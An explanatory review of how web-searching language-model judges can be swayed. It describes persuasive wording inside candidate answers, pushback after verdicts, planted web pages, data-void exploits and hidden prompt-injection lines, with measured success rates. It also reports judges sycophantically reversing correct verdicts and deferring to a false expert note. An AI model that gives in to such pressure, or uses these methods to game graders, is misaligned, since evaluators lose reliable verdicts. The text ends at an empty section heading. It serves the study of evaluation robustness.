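# Language-Model Judges with Web Search: How Retrieval Changes Their Vulnerability to Persuasion

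## What a language-model judge does, and what changes when it can search the web

A language-model judge is a language model that gives a verdict or a score on someone else's work, such as an answer to a question, a factual claim or one side of an argument. Researchers turned to such judges because human graders are slow and expensive and often disagree. Older automatic metrics mostly count the words that an answer shares with a reference text, so they miss correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. The judge usually reads the question, the candidate answer and perhaps a list of criteria. It then returns a grade or, if given two candidates, a preference between them.

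*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how widely judges' verdicts are now used. Developers use them to compare models and to filter synthetic training text. They also use them as rewards in training. The judge scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, so a mistake the judge makes regularly can carry over into the new model. Fact-checking systems use judges to label claims. Judges also assess arguments. In AgentsCourt, a simulated courtroom that the survey covers, models argue for plaintiff and defendant before the system reaches a legal decision, and *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) tests language models as raters of long speeches on controversial topics. Research on arguing before a judge mostly uses two set-ups. In a debate, two advocates argue for opposing answers. In a consultancy, the judge hears only one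 advisor, who argues for a single answer, whether it is right or wrong.

In all these uses, there may be a persuader, meaning a person or model that has an incentive to get a particular verdict whether or not it is correct. For example, a company would like its model to rank high on a leaderboard, and a model in training is rewarded for whatever the judge accepts.

### Judging from memory and judging from documents

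Web search can help a judge reject a false answer. In *SAGE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) asked a language model who sings the theme song of the television show *Half & Half*, and it answered Erica Campbell. Closed-book judges, which had no search tool or supplied documents, accepted the answer. A judge with web search found sources that name Melonie Daniels and rejected it. The closed-book judges made a parametric judgement, which rests only on what a model learned in training and stored in its parameters. The judge with search made a grounded judgement, which rests on documents it retrieved. The experiment compared judges with and without search, and nobody had tampered with the search results, so it shows what search can correct when no persuader interferes.

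Lack of knowledge only partly explains why closed-book judges accept false answers. Badshah et al. also found judges accepting claims that contradicted the correct answers the same model gave when asked the question directly. In those cases, the judge's prior, meaning its answer or belief before it receives arguments or evidence, was correct but did not determine the verdict. You et al. point out that a judge limited to its knowledge from training may also mark down a valid answer simply because it is not part of that knowledge.

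A judge that can search the web can still rely on its prior knowledge. Badshah and colleagues' instructions allow their searching judge to fall back on its own knowledge when the evidence is inconclusive. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a judge that checks facts by web search, and they note that the model's own reading is the only check on the search results. Their tools improved agreement with the correct labels in many, but not all, of their tests.

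### The search loop, and who can influence each step

Most searching judges repeat a short cycle, though the details differ. In another example from Badshah and colleagues, the question was when a pitcher last threw a perfect game in baseball (a game in which no opposing batter reaches base). The candidate answer was Félix Hernández in August 2012, which had been correct for more than a decade.

The judge first writes a search query. In the baseball case, it based the query only on the question and searched for the last perfect game in major-league history. If a judge borrows words from the candidate answer, the answer's author can influence what it finds, because searching for an unusual phrase leads to pages that use it. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) examines search terms for which little reliable material exists. An outside publisher can publish material on these terms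 before anyone else does, without controlling the model or the search engine. After the shooting at Sutherland Springs in November 2017, false claims blaming left-wing groups were online before official information was, and searches for the town's name returned those claims.

Next the search engine returns a list of results. According to *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), each result consists of an address, a title, a snippet (the short summary under the title) and sometimes the text of the page. The publisher writes the title and often the text behind the snippet. The engine selects and ranks pages from its source pool, the set of documents that the tool can return, which may be the open web or a curated archive. A page left off the list has no effect on the verdict, whether it is true or false. *SearchInject* (2026) therefore treats selection as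 a separate requirement, because a page can matter only if the engine retrieves and ranks it and the system admits it to the model's context.

The judge may then open some of the pages, where the publisher controls every word. Whoever wrote the candidate answer can also influence the judge by citing a source that it goes on to read. A planted source is a page that someone has published or altered so that a model will retrieve and believe it. Opening pages is a limited safeguard because many will not open. In the stored search results that Chen and colleagues used, paywalls and blocks on automated reading left only a snippet for about 30 per cent of the ordinary pages.

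Summarising comes after reading. No outsider takes part in this step, but a summary can omit the source of a claim, leaving the judge unable to tell a careful source from a careless one. Honest pages disagree often enough for that to matter. The baseball judge learned from its first search that Domingo Germán had pitched a perfect game on June 28, 2023. CBS Sports' *Eury Pérez pulled from perfect game after seven innings vs. Athletics* (2026) gives the same date and confirms that Germán's perfect game was still the latest in July 2026. Reporting on the same evening, the Associated Press' *Miami Marlins pitcher Eury Pérez removed after throwing 7 perfect innings* (2026) puts Germán's game on July 28, 2023. A judge checking the exact date could find both pages even if no one were trying to persuade it.

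The judge must now search again or stop. The baseball judge wrote a second query, about perfect games after 2012. Some systems run a fixed number of rounds. Others stop when the evidence looks sufficient or the verdict no longer changes, but You et al. warn that these signals alone don't show that the judge's confidence is justified. Stopping early helps a persuader whose page turns up early. Further searching helps the judge only if it finds other people's pages, and Chen et al. assume a publisher who has prepared for the likely follow-up queries as well as the main one.

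The last step is the verdict, which in the baseball case was that the answer was false. The judge bases it on the question, the candidate answer, its notes on the evidence and its prior. Whoever wrote the answer can influence the judge again here, because a confident or well-written answer can affect how it reads ambiguous notes. Publishers can influence the verdict by agreeing with one another. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge that when several sources repeat the same error, their judge has no way to discount them.

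### Argument, evidence and hidden instructions

Someone who wants the wrong verdict on the *Half & Half* question can seek it in two honest-looking ways. The first is to write the judge a confident explanation of why the singer must be Erica Campbell. This is persuasion by argument, which works through what the persuader tells the judge, and a closed-book judge is as exposed to it as any other. The second is to publish a page crediting Campbell, then point the judge to it or wait for the judge to find it. This is persuasion by evidence, and it works only on a judge that reads sources. A persuader can easily combine the two, for example by citing sources in an argument.

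Instructions hidden in a page are a different problem from false evidence. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) defines indirect prompt injection as a class of attacks that induce a model to follow instructions embedded in untrusted outside content. These attacks are possible because many applications put the developer's instructions and third-party text into one stream of language, with no reliable boundary between them. For example, a page might contain a concealed line ordering the model to mark the answer correct, which provides no evidence about the answer. A judge that never obeyed text in documents would be safe from that order, but it would be just as exposed to a page falsely asserting that Campbell sang the theme, because it must still weigh what documents assert.

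Chen and colleagues measured both kinds on 13 models, comparing clean with manipulated results. The models were acting as search agents that recommended products and services, not as judges. Hidden instructions succeeded in 0.3 per cent of cases on average, a single page with forged authority in 14.2 per cent, and several pages imitating independent agreement in 24.8 per cent. Part of that gap is due to placement, because the instructions were in parts of the page that a human reader does not see. Factual-looking claims in the same hidden places succeeded in only 2.4 per cent of cases, and one model accounted for more than half of that figure. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026) held the pages and their order fixed, and likewise found that plain claims generally shifted a model's recommendations more than inserted commands did.

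Persuaders also differ in their intent and in the knowledge they can draw on, and *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge* (Ming, Ke and colleagues, 2025) classifies them by both. In its experiments, the persuader is called the judge, and the system under test is a question-answering model that receives the judge's criticism and may revise its answer. A constructive judge offers corrections, a hypercritical judge calls every answer wrong, and a malicious judge intervenes only when the answer is right. A judge may have only stock phrases of doubt, may argue from what it learned in training and invent studies if needed, or may quote passages retrieved from the web. The model's revisions were most damaging when the criticism came with retrieved passages.

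### How researchers measure a judge's vulnerability

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match a reference label, which may come from human graders or from another model given the correct answer. When a judge picks the better of two answers, guessing gives an accuracy of about 50 per cent, as Findeis and colleagues note.

The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change under pressure, whether rightly or wrongly. A judge that never flipped would look robust but would also never correct a mistake. Suppose a judge gets 70 of 100 verdicts right, and a persuader then turns 20 right verdicts wrong and 5 wrong ones right. The flip rate is 25 per cent, but accuracy falls by only 15 points, to 55 per cent. Ming and colleagues measure the useful changes with a recovery score, the share of initially wrong answers that end up right. Here it would be 5 out of 30, or 17 per cent.

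The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the model ends up endorsing what the attacker wanted. It depends heavily on what the experimenters grant the attacker. Chen and colleagues assume that the planted pages have already reached the search results, so their percentages do not account for how often placement fails. *SearchInject* distinguishes exposure to hostile pages from successful attacks. Its filter cut models' exposure by about 83 per cent, but the paper does not treat this as an equal fall in successful attacks.

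Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce. Its formula is κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement to expect if each grader handed out the same proportions of verdicts at random. Take 100 invented answers, graded by humans and by a lenient judge:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans say correct | 78 | 2 | 80 |
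| Humans say wrong | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The two agree on 78 + 4 = 82 answers. The agreement expected by chance is 0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.06 = 0.764, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764), or about 0.24. Kappa is low because the judge caught only 4 of the 20 wrong answers. If half the answers had been wrong and the judge had rejected half, the same 82 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.64. Kappa can also be too low for a competent judge when nearly all answers fall into one class, so Badshah and colleagues report a second measure that gives both classes equal weight. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026) gives a real example of high kappa. Two people and two other models relabelled 100 reasoning traces that a model judge had sorted into four categories, and they agreed with the judge on 96 to 97 per cent, with kappa above 0.94.

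### Three views of what search does

None of these measures settles whether search makes a judge easier or harder to mislead, because studies make two different comparisons. Some compare a judge that can search with the same judge working without search (closed-book), while others compare a searching judge's performance on clean and manipulated results. For example, a judge might be right 60 per cent of the time closed-book, 85 per cent with clean search results and 70 per cent when the results include planted sources. The planted sources lower its accuracy by 15 points, but it is still 10 points more accurate than it was without search.

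One view is that search protects a judge, because documents give it something besides plausibility to check a claim against. Another is that search exposes a judge to influence from anyone who can publish a page. Support for this view comes from experiments such as *The Synthetic Web* (2026), in which one false article at the top of the results collapsed the accuracy of six search agents, even though they could also reach true sources. A third view is that the effect depends on what the judge already knows and where it searches. This is close to the finding of *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) that what a judge is shown matters more than which model is judging.

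## How judges without search are argued out of correct verdicts

A judge without search has only the question, the candidate answer and whatever a persuader adds. Measuring the effect of search requires knowing how often argument alone persuades such a judge to abandon a correct verdict.

### Persuasive wording inside a candidate answer

The simplest way to persuade a judge is to leave a wrong answer unchanged and add a sentence asking for a better mark. Hwang, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) on maths solutions, whose correctness doesn't depend on wording. They used GPT-4o to write solutions with deliberate errors to questions from six maths benchmarks, and human reviewers checked the results. Fourteen closed-book judges scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without persuasive language.

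The researchers tested seven techniques. In "consistency", the solution's author claims the judge has approved similar reasoning before. In "reciprocity", the author asks the judge to recognise the effort behind the work. In "authority", the author says a mathematician has checked the solution. The other four were flattery, pity, a claim that most people agree, and an appeal to the judge's identity as a logical model.

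Scores for wrong solutions often rose, but only slightly. Across four judges and six benchmarks, reciprocity raised the average score in 23 of 24 combinations, consistency in 22 and pity in only 7. The largest rise was 8 per cent, when consistency moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's average on competition problems from 3.88 to 4.19 out of 5. Its high score before any persuasion is arguably a bigger problem than the increase. Hwang and colleagues count any rise as a success, however small, but GPT-4o's scores rose in only 14 of its 42 combinations of technique and benchmark. They fell on all six benchmarks when the author claimed majority support, so GPT-4o may sometimes have penalised the attempt.

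Larger models were not reliably harder to persuade. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 inflated scores more often than the 8-billion version, and GPT-4o more often than GPT-4o mini. All fourteen judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

Hwang and colleagues ran their remaining tests on one mid-sized judge, Qwen 2.5 14B. Combining consistency with the appeal to identity raised its scores by 6 to 11 per cent, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for consistency alone. When the judge compared two solutions, adding the consistency claim to one raised that solution's share of wins from 36 to 42 per cent. Almost all of the gain came from comparisons that had been ties, and the other solution's share barely changed. Instructing the judge to ignore persuasion weakened some techniques but had little effect on others, including reciprocity. Asking it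 to reason step by step tended to increase the inflation, because the persuasive language carried over into its justification.

### Challenges after the verdict

A persuader who can reply to the judge has a much larger effect. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini choose the better of two chatbot answers to each of 100 prompts. Dutta and Moharir then challenged the choice by expressing doubt, saying that outside experts disagreed, or giving reasons to prefer a particular answer. The judges couldn't look anything up and the answers stayed the same, so only the conversation could change a verdict.

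Repeating the question changed 2 of 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. Challenges in favour of the rejected answer reversed 49 per cent, and those that cited experts reversed 74 per cent.

Those figures come from a test in which every challenge opposed the judge's verdict. In another test, Dutta and Moharir picked the answer to argue for without regard to what the judge had chosen. Reversals fell to 19 per cent overall and 32 per cent for expert disagreement. The judges chose the answer the challenge supported 49 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 51 per cent after a neutral request, so about half of the reversals went against that answer. The judges seem to have reacted to being challenged more than to the case for either answer. A challenge can still work for a persuader who knows the verdict and wants the opposite one, because a judge with two options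 can only switch to the other.

The judges' stated confidence gave little warning that they had been argued out of a correct verdict. Their average rating fell from 89 to 82 out of 100, and every rating stayed between 70 and 100. After reversing a verdict, the judges usually gave reasons that overlapped little with their original ones. Dutta and Moharir interpret this as rationalisation, although a judge that had found a real mistake would also need new reasons.

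Human raters had recorded their own preferences for 86 of the pairs. By that standard, 64 per cent of the reversals made the verdict worse. Yet the judges were more willing to abandon wrong verdicts (54 per cent of them) than right ones (45 per cent). Most reversals did harm because 68 per cent of the original verdicts were right, which left more right verdicts to lose. If a judge starts with accuracy *a*, and pressure flips right verdicts at rate *r* and wrong ones at rate *w*, then:

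harmful share of flips = *ar* / (*ar* + (1 − *a*)*w*)

The share of abandoned verdicts that were correct is therefore (0.68 × 0.45) / (0.68 × 0.45 + 0.32 × 0.54), or about 0.64. If *a* is a judge's initial accuracy, and *w* and *r* are the rates at which it gives up wrong and right verdicts, pressure improves accuracy only if *w*/*r* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). The more accurate the judge is initially, the higher *w*/*r* must be. A judge that is right 68 per cent of the time would have to give up wrong verdicts at more than twice the rate of right ones, but these judges did so at only 1.2 times the rate.

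### Sustained pressure on newer judges

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, applied similar pressure to nine newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 14 tasks covered safety, toxicity, detecting AI-written text, and whether answers to political questions hedged or refused. Half the tasks required a binary verdict and half a rating from 1 to 5. The researchers compared each closed-book judge's verdict under pressure with the one it had given without pressure.

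Most challenges followed a script, which the researchers repeated for up to ten turns. In the hardest test, another language model read the conversation so far and wrote a new argument each turn to persuade the judge. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that had changed after one turn and after ten. On the five-point scale, a rating generally had to move by at least two points to count as changed.

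| Pressure | Two-way, 1 turn | Two-way, 10 turns | Five-point, 1 turn | Five-point, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0 | 26.7 | 0.5 | 12.3 |
| Counterargument | 19.4 | 24.0 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| Argument from an expert | 21.5 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 12.7 |
| Three reviewers who agree | 32.3 | 43.5 | 22.0 | 39.6 |
| Mixture of the above | 21.7 | 37.1 | 8.5 | 23.7 |
| Model persuader | 30.5 | 54.5 | 10.2 | 44.5 |

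For comparison, repeating the question or making irrelevant changes to it altered 2 to 9 per cent of verdicts, depending on the judge. The judges differed much more after a first scripted challenge, when GPT-5 changed 32 per cent of its verdicts on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7 per cent.

The paper's headline figures, 25 to 71 per cent under fixed pushback and 62 to 91 per cent against a model persuader, are higher than most of those in the table. Both ranges match averages for individual tasks across all nine judges, so they don't show the spread between the most and least stable judges. The higher range also counts a verdict as changed if any of three persuaders changed it.

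Expert authority was much weaker here than in Dutta and Moharir's experiment. Attributing a counterargument to an expert with 15 years' experience changed only about two more two-way verdicts in a hundred than the same argument without the expert. Invented agreement between three reviewers worked far better, but that challenge usually contained three arguments, so it isn't clear how much of the effect came from the number of reviewers. Apparent agreement also swayed Chen and colleagues' search agents more than forged authority did.

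Where reference labels existed, 56 to 63 per cent of verdict changes under scripted pressure were for the worse, as were 70 per cent of those under the model persuader. By the formula above, a judge that is right 70 per cent of the time and flips at random also makes 70 per cent of its changes for the worse, so these figures don't show that judges are drawn to wrong answers. But the judges were rarely selective enough to benefit from changing their verdicts. Only 3 of 60 combinations of dataset, scale and pressure had a significant majority of changes for the better.

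The researchers chose borderline cases, which raises some of these rates. On an ordinary sample from one safety dataset, scripted pressure changed 12 to 20 per cent of verdicts instead of 18 to 29 per cent. The model persuaders changed about 70 per cent in both samples, so persistent, tailored argument is also a problem in clearer cases. The best easily obtained predictor of a change was disagreement among the nine judges before any pressure. Dutta and Moharir saw the same pattern with two judges, whose reversal rate was 43 per cent where they had initially agreed and 75 per cent where they had disagreed.

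### Judges that reward what they already believe

Judges can also be too hard to persuade. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to rate how persuasive arguments were, from 1 to 7. Their dataset, ConvinceQA, contains 27,756 arguments about 1,263 claims, with matched arguments for opposing positions. Some instructions explicitly told the judge to assess the rhetoric whether or not it agreed with the argument.

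In one example, a judge gave the sentence "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a score of 1, but gave the same sentence a 6 when "cannot" replaced "can". Human raters gave both a 1, since neither sentence offers any reason to believe it. Across the models, a judge's agreement with a claim was enough on its own to produce gaps of up to 3.4 points, and a bare assertion that a judge agreed with could score higher than a well-made argument for the other side. None of the four prompts the researchers tried removed the gap for harmful claims or misinformation.

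In 88 per cent of the failures that Zahraei and colleagues analysed, the judge gave a high score even though its written reasoning mentioned the lack of evidence. The reasoning often justified the score on the grounds that the claim was generally accepted.

Most people want a judge to favour true claims, so the researchers tested the effect of belief separately from truth. They invented a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, and trained a small model on about a thousand documents praising him. The model's score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, while its score for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect. These are the most striking cases, and the average shifts were between about 1 and 1.7 points. Because Anvik is invented, there are no facts about him, so the changes must have come from what the model was trained to believe.

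This bias is useful in a fact-checker, which should reject the bleach claim however well someone argues for it, but it also makes the fact-checker hard to correct when its prior is wrong. In a debate judge, which should score how well each side argues, the bias is a flaw. Zahraei and colleagues found that models gave the true side up to 2.2 points more for speeches with identical structure.

### Why a flip rate does not measure gullibility

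The experiments in which judges easily abandoned correct verdicts applied a different kind of pressure from those in which judges clung to their beliefs. Dutta and Moharir told their judges that a verdict was mistaken, while Zahraei and colleagues' judges read arguments about the world, and their beliefs about the subject influenced the score. A judge can change its verdict without changing the belief behind it, since Badshah and colleagues found that a judge's prior does not always determine its verdict.

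The same model can show both tendencies, seeming stubborn until someone objects and then giving in too easily. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) tested question-answering models rather than judges. The models gave an answer, received advice and then made a final choice. They favoured their earlier answer when they could see it. They also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted that answer, but not to advice that supported it.

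A flip rate also combines good changes with bad ones. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) separated them using about 760,000 replayed conversations with 11 models. These models, too, were facing pushback rather than serving as judges. Each replay had a matching control without the pushback, and one set of questions was arithmetic, with known answers.

When challenged on the arithmetic, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both changed many answers, but only Sonnet 4.6 became more accurate by doing so. Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation. It showed its working in 15 per cent of replies without pushback and in 70 to 91 per cent under most of the polite challenges, and at least 85 per cent of the replies with working reached the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in without showing any working. When a user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, Haiku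 4.5 was about 16 percentage points more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one.

Which models move most also depends on the type of pushback. On moral questions, Huang and Zhang ranked the models by how far they moved when a user asserted the opposite view, and again by how far they moved when a user disputed the answer without offering another. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01, so a single flip rate can't show which of two models is easier to persuade in general.

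A better measure would count giving in to bad arguments and resisting good ones as separate errors. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) does this for models that predict whether a reply would change the mind of the person who wrote a post. It reports how often a model accepts replies that failed to persuade that person, and how often it recognises those that succeeded. The labels record whether a reply was persuasive, not whether it was true. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar aim for legal decisions, that a decision-maker should be open to compelling arguments without being overly impressionable. Hard legal questions have no agreed right answer to score against, which makes the two errors difficult to separate.

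### What a search tool could repair

Search could help most when a judge gives in because it lacks a fact, such as who sang the *Half & Half* theme. It might also let the judge check a factual challenge before accepting or rejecting it, as Sonnet 4.6 did in arithmetic by recalculating.

But many of the failures above did not depend on a missing fact. Hwang and colleagues' judges already had everything they needed to find the errors in the maths, and flattery works through style and social pressure. No web page can settle whether a political answer hedges too much, and one is unlikely to show whether an unfamiliar passage was written by AI, the task on which the judges in *Jagged Judges* were least stable. When a persuader says only that "experts disagree", the judge has no name to look up.

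Search would not fix belief-driven scoring either. In the bleach example, it would confirm the judge's belief, and the judge would still reward agreement with it. When the belief is wrong, the judge may not accept the correction. Zahraei and colleagues also gave models a document supporting a claim that conflicted with their training, and five of the models let their beliefs override the document at rates between 19 and 90 per cent.

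A judge can defer to a false claim even after finding the right evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that could inspect files, query databases and run code to check another AI agent's work. It compared each judge's verdicts with and without a false note from a supposed expert, so it doesn't show whether the tools helped overall. With the note, judges reversed up to 40 per cent of their correct verdicts. In the two Claude judges, 67 to 75 per cent of these harmful reversals came after the judge had checked the work and stated the right conclusion. For Sonnet 4.6, one of the two, a one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews cut harmful reversals from 18 to 5 per cent, but also cut helpful corrections from 30 to 12 per cent.

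## The view that search protects a judge

The strongest argument for search is that it lets a judge check a persuader's claims instead of trusting them. When its training didn't cover a subject, a judge without search can only go by how plausible an answer sounds, and a persuader can easily make a wrong answer sound plausible. Search adds documents that the persuader didn't write, so a wrong answer also has to agree with what other people have published to convince the judge.

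Search might also help a judge that can answer a question correctly on its own but would still accept a false answer, because a document containing the correct answer would clearly contradict the false one.

This view assumes that the search engine returns a relevant page, that the judge reads it properly and that the persuader hasn't planted it. The experiments that favour search didn't test the last assumption, because nobody tampered with the search results.

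### How SAGE checks an answer

Badshah and colleagues built SAGE, a judge that searches the web and grades short factual answers as true or false. One test question was which tennis player was born first, Javier Frana or Sherwood Stewart. The candidate answer was Stewart, on the grounds that he was born in 1957 and Frana in 1966.

SAGE first writes a search query from the question alone, in this case "Javier Frana birthday". It reads up to three snippets from the results without opening the pages. The model then summarizes the snippets. Here it wrote that Frana was born on December 25, 1966 and that the search had found nothing about Stewart.

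In the next step, reflection, the model compares the summary with the question and the candidate answer. It records whether the evidence supports the answer, contradicts it or is inconclusive, and what information is still missing. Here, Stewart's date of birth was missing. SAGE saves the query, summary and reflection in a running memory and uses them to write the next query. The second search found that Stewart was born in 1946.

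SAGE runs three rounds by default, then uses the accumulated summaries and reflections to produce a verdict with an explanation. It accepted the answer about Stewart because he was the older player, and flagged 1957 as wrong only in the explanation.

SAGE uses one model for every role and makes ten model calls and three searches per answer. On average it took about 26 seconds, compared with under two for the same judge without search, and cost less than half a cent.

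### Why the first query leaves out the candidate answer

Because SAGE writes its first query from the question alone, whoever wrote the candidate answer can't steer the first set of results. A query that included the answer, such as "Sherwood Stewart born 1957", would have favoured pages that repeat the mistake.

Later queries lose some of this independence. SAGE's instructions for them leave out the candidate answer but include the latest reflection, which the model wrote after reading that answer. Details from the answer can therefore reach the query through the reflection, as the year 2012 did in the second query about perfect games in baseball. It did no harm in that case, since looking for games after 2012 was a sensible way to test the claim.

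Search may have done harm in another case. The question was when the new Royal Liverpool Hospital opened "before redevelopment", and the correct answer was 1978. The candidate answer was 2022, when the redeveloped hospital opened. SAGE's first search found the 1978 date. Its second query included "redevelopment opening date 2022" and returned pages about the later opening. The reflection still noted that the answer didn't fit the question, but the judge accepted it.

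Badshah and colleagues checked 299 queries from cases in which SAGE disagreed with human raters, and found that only 13 of the 199 later queries were off topic. This suggests that searches rarely drift off topic, but a query can be on topic and still lean towards the candidate answer, as the Liverpool query did. Keeping the answer out of the first query plausibly helps, but their tests of SAGE's components don't isolate its effect.

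### What search gained, and what it cost

The main experiment compares the same judges with and without search. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro each answered 300 questions from each of five sets, and each graded all three models' answers. For two of the sets, three graduate researchers also graded the answers. HotpotQA requires combining facts from several sources, and AmbigQA contains questions that can be read in more than one way.

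When GPT-4o mini graded its own answers, search raised its agreement with the human majority from a kappa of 0.38 to 0.70 on HotpotQA and from 0.38 to 0.91 on AmbigQA. Kappa rose in all 18 combinations of judge, answering model and question set that the humans graded. With search, even Qwen3 4B, a small open model, reached 0.53 on HotpotQA and 0.60 on AmbigQA, well above GPT-4o mini without search.

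Most of the improvement came from accepting fewer wrong answers. Badshah and colleagues show wrong acceptances only in a chart, but approximate rates follow from other figures they report. Suppose a judge accepts a share *A* of the answers, a share *C* is actually correct, and the judge's verdict is right in a share *M* of cases. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections together make up 1 − *M*, and the difference between them is *A* − *C*, so:

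wrongly accepted = (1 − *M* + *A* − *C*) / 2

wrongly rejected = (1 − *M* − *A* + *C*) / 2

On HotpotQA, GPT-4o mini without search accepted 77 per cent of its own answers, although only 50 per cent were correct, and its verdict was right 63 per cent of the time. It therefore wrongly accepted 32 per cent of all answers and wrongly rejected 5 per cent. The table gives the same percentages for all five question sets. GPT-4 labelled the answers by comparing them with the correct ones. Because of rounding, the results are accurate only to about a percentage point.

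| Question set | Wrongly accepted, no search | Wrongly accepted, search | Wrongly rejected, no search | Wrongly rejected, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 23 | 8.5 | 7 | 8.5 |
| FreshQA (recent events) | 38.5 | 17 | 2.5 | 5 |
| HotpotQA (several facts combined) | 32 | 10.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| NQ-Open (real Google queries) | 34 | 19.5 | 1 | 6.5 |
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 12 | 10.5 | 2 | 3.5 |

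Search reduced wrong acceptances on every set, by more than half on three, but it also increased wrong rejections on every set, partly because a judge can treat missing evidence as evidence against an answer. One question asked which tournament an actor in the film *Wing Chun* had won several times, and the candidate answer was a wushu tournament won by Donnie Yen. The snippets confirmed that Yen was in the film but didn't mention any tournament, so SAGE rejected the answer, which human raters had accepted. Search therefore makes it harder to persuade a judge to accept a false answer, but it may slightly help a persuader get a rival's correct answer rejected.

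Closed-book judges were lenient towards other models' answers as well as their own. On AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted 88 per cent of GPT-4o mini's answers and 81 per cent of its own, although its own were slightly more often correct. Badshah and colleagues describe its high marks for its own answers as a bias in its own favour, but these figures don't support that.

TriviaQA is the main exception to the benefits of search. Search raised agreement with GPT-4's labels in 41 of the 45 combinations of judge, answering model and question set, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in two. Both falls were on TriviaQA with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, from 84 to 82 per cent and from 81 to 80 per cent. There was little to gain on that set because the closed-book judges already agreed with the labels 79 to 86 per cent of the time. That agreement is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems,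 since between 80 and 82 per cent of the answers were correct and a judge that accepted every answer would have done about as well.

These results are good evidence that search corrects ordinary mistakes, but much weaker evidence that it protects a judge from persuasion. The wrong answers were models' ordinary errors, and nobody chose them to fool a judge. Web pages usually contradict an error about a baseball record or a theme song, but a persuader can pick a claim that few pages discuss. The three main judges are also several generations old. Newer models have more factual knowledge, so they may need search less on questions like these, but they may also use the results better.

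*TALE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) had already described the same method and reported the same main results, so the two papers are one piece of evidence. The earlier paper does warn that the judge may be sycophantic, going along with false claims instead of assessing them critically.

### How much of the gain comes from the sources

A searching judge also reasons for longer than a closed-book one, which could explain some of its advantage. Badshah and colleagues tested several alternatives that use less compute, again with GPT-4o mini grading its own answers. The table gives kappa against the human majority.

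| Method | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| One closed-book verdict | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Majority of ten closed-book verdicts | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Majority of three different closed-book models | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| One search, then a verdict | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| One search, with summary and reflection | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Three searches, with summaries and reflections | 0.91 | 0.70 |

A vote among three models without search did almost as well as a single search. The full process, which combines more sources with more reasoning about them, had the clearest advantage. Agreement fell after a fourth round, and Badshah and colleagues blame the drop on redundant and irrelevant material.

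The search engine also mattered. With the full process, kappa on AmbigQA was 0.91 with Serper, 0.85 with Brave and 0.70 with Tavily. After only one Tavily search, the judge's kappa on HotpotQA was 0.36, slightly lower than with no search. Nobody had manipulated the search results, so a judge can lose the benefit of searching just by using the sources carelessly.

Findeis and colleagues tested more strictly whether the sources are responsible, because they compared their searching judge with better-prompted judges as well as simple ones. They had GPT-4o mini write two long factual answers to each of 100 questions, then inserted one to three errors into one answer of each pair. The judge had to choose the answer without the inserted errors. Its fact-checking tool splits an answer into individual claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, and searches the web for support.

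A GPT-4o judge with a simple instruction to pick the better answer was right 63 per cent of the time, and adding the tool raised this to 81 per cent. Most of that gain was also available from a better prompt. With the longer ArenaHard prompt, which includes an instruction to write its own answer for comparison, GPT-4o reached 78 per cent without search, and adding the tool raised its score only to 80 per cent. The two versions with the tool were nearly the same system, because they used the original judge only when no tool seemed useful, in about 2 per cent of cases.

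This fits the finding that closed-book judges accept claims they could have recognised as false. Writing an answer first makes a judge recall relevant facts before it assesses someone else's claim. Search may sometimes help similarly, by giving the judge something to compare the claim with. Search has a clearer advantage when the judge has nothing relevant to recall, as with events after its training. In Badshah and colleagues' experiment, search cut GPT-4o mini's wrong acceptances on recent events by more than 20 percentage points.

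Findeis and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with web search and a code interpreter but without their step-by-step procedure for using them. Its accuracy did not noticeably improve on any of the four datasets, and with the ArenaHard prompt it often failed to give a verdict in the required format. GPT-4o is an old model, and later ones are much better at using tools, so this result may not hold for current judges.

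### Where checking did not help

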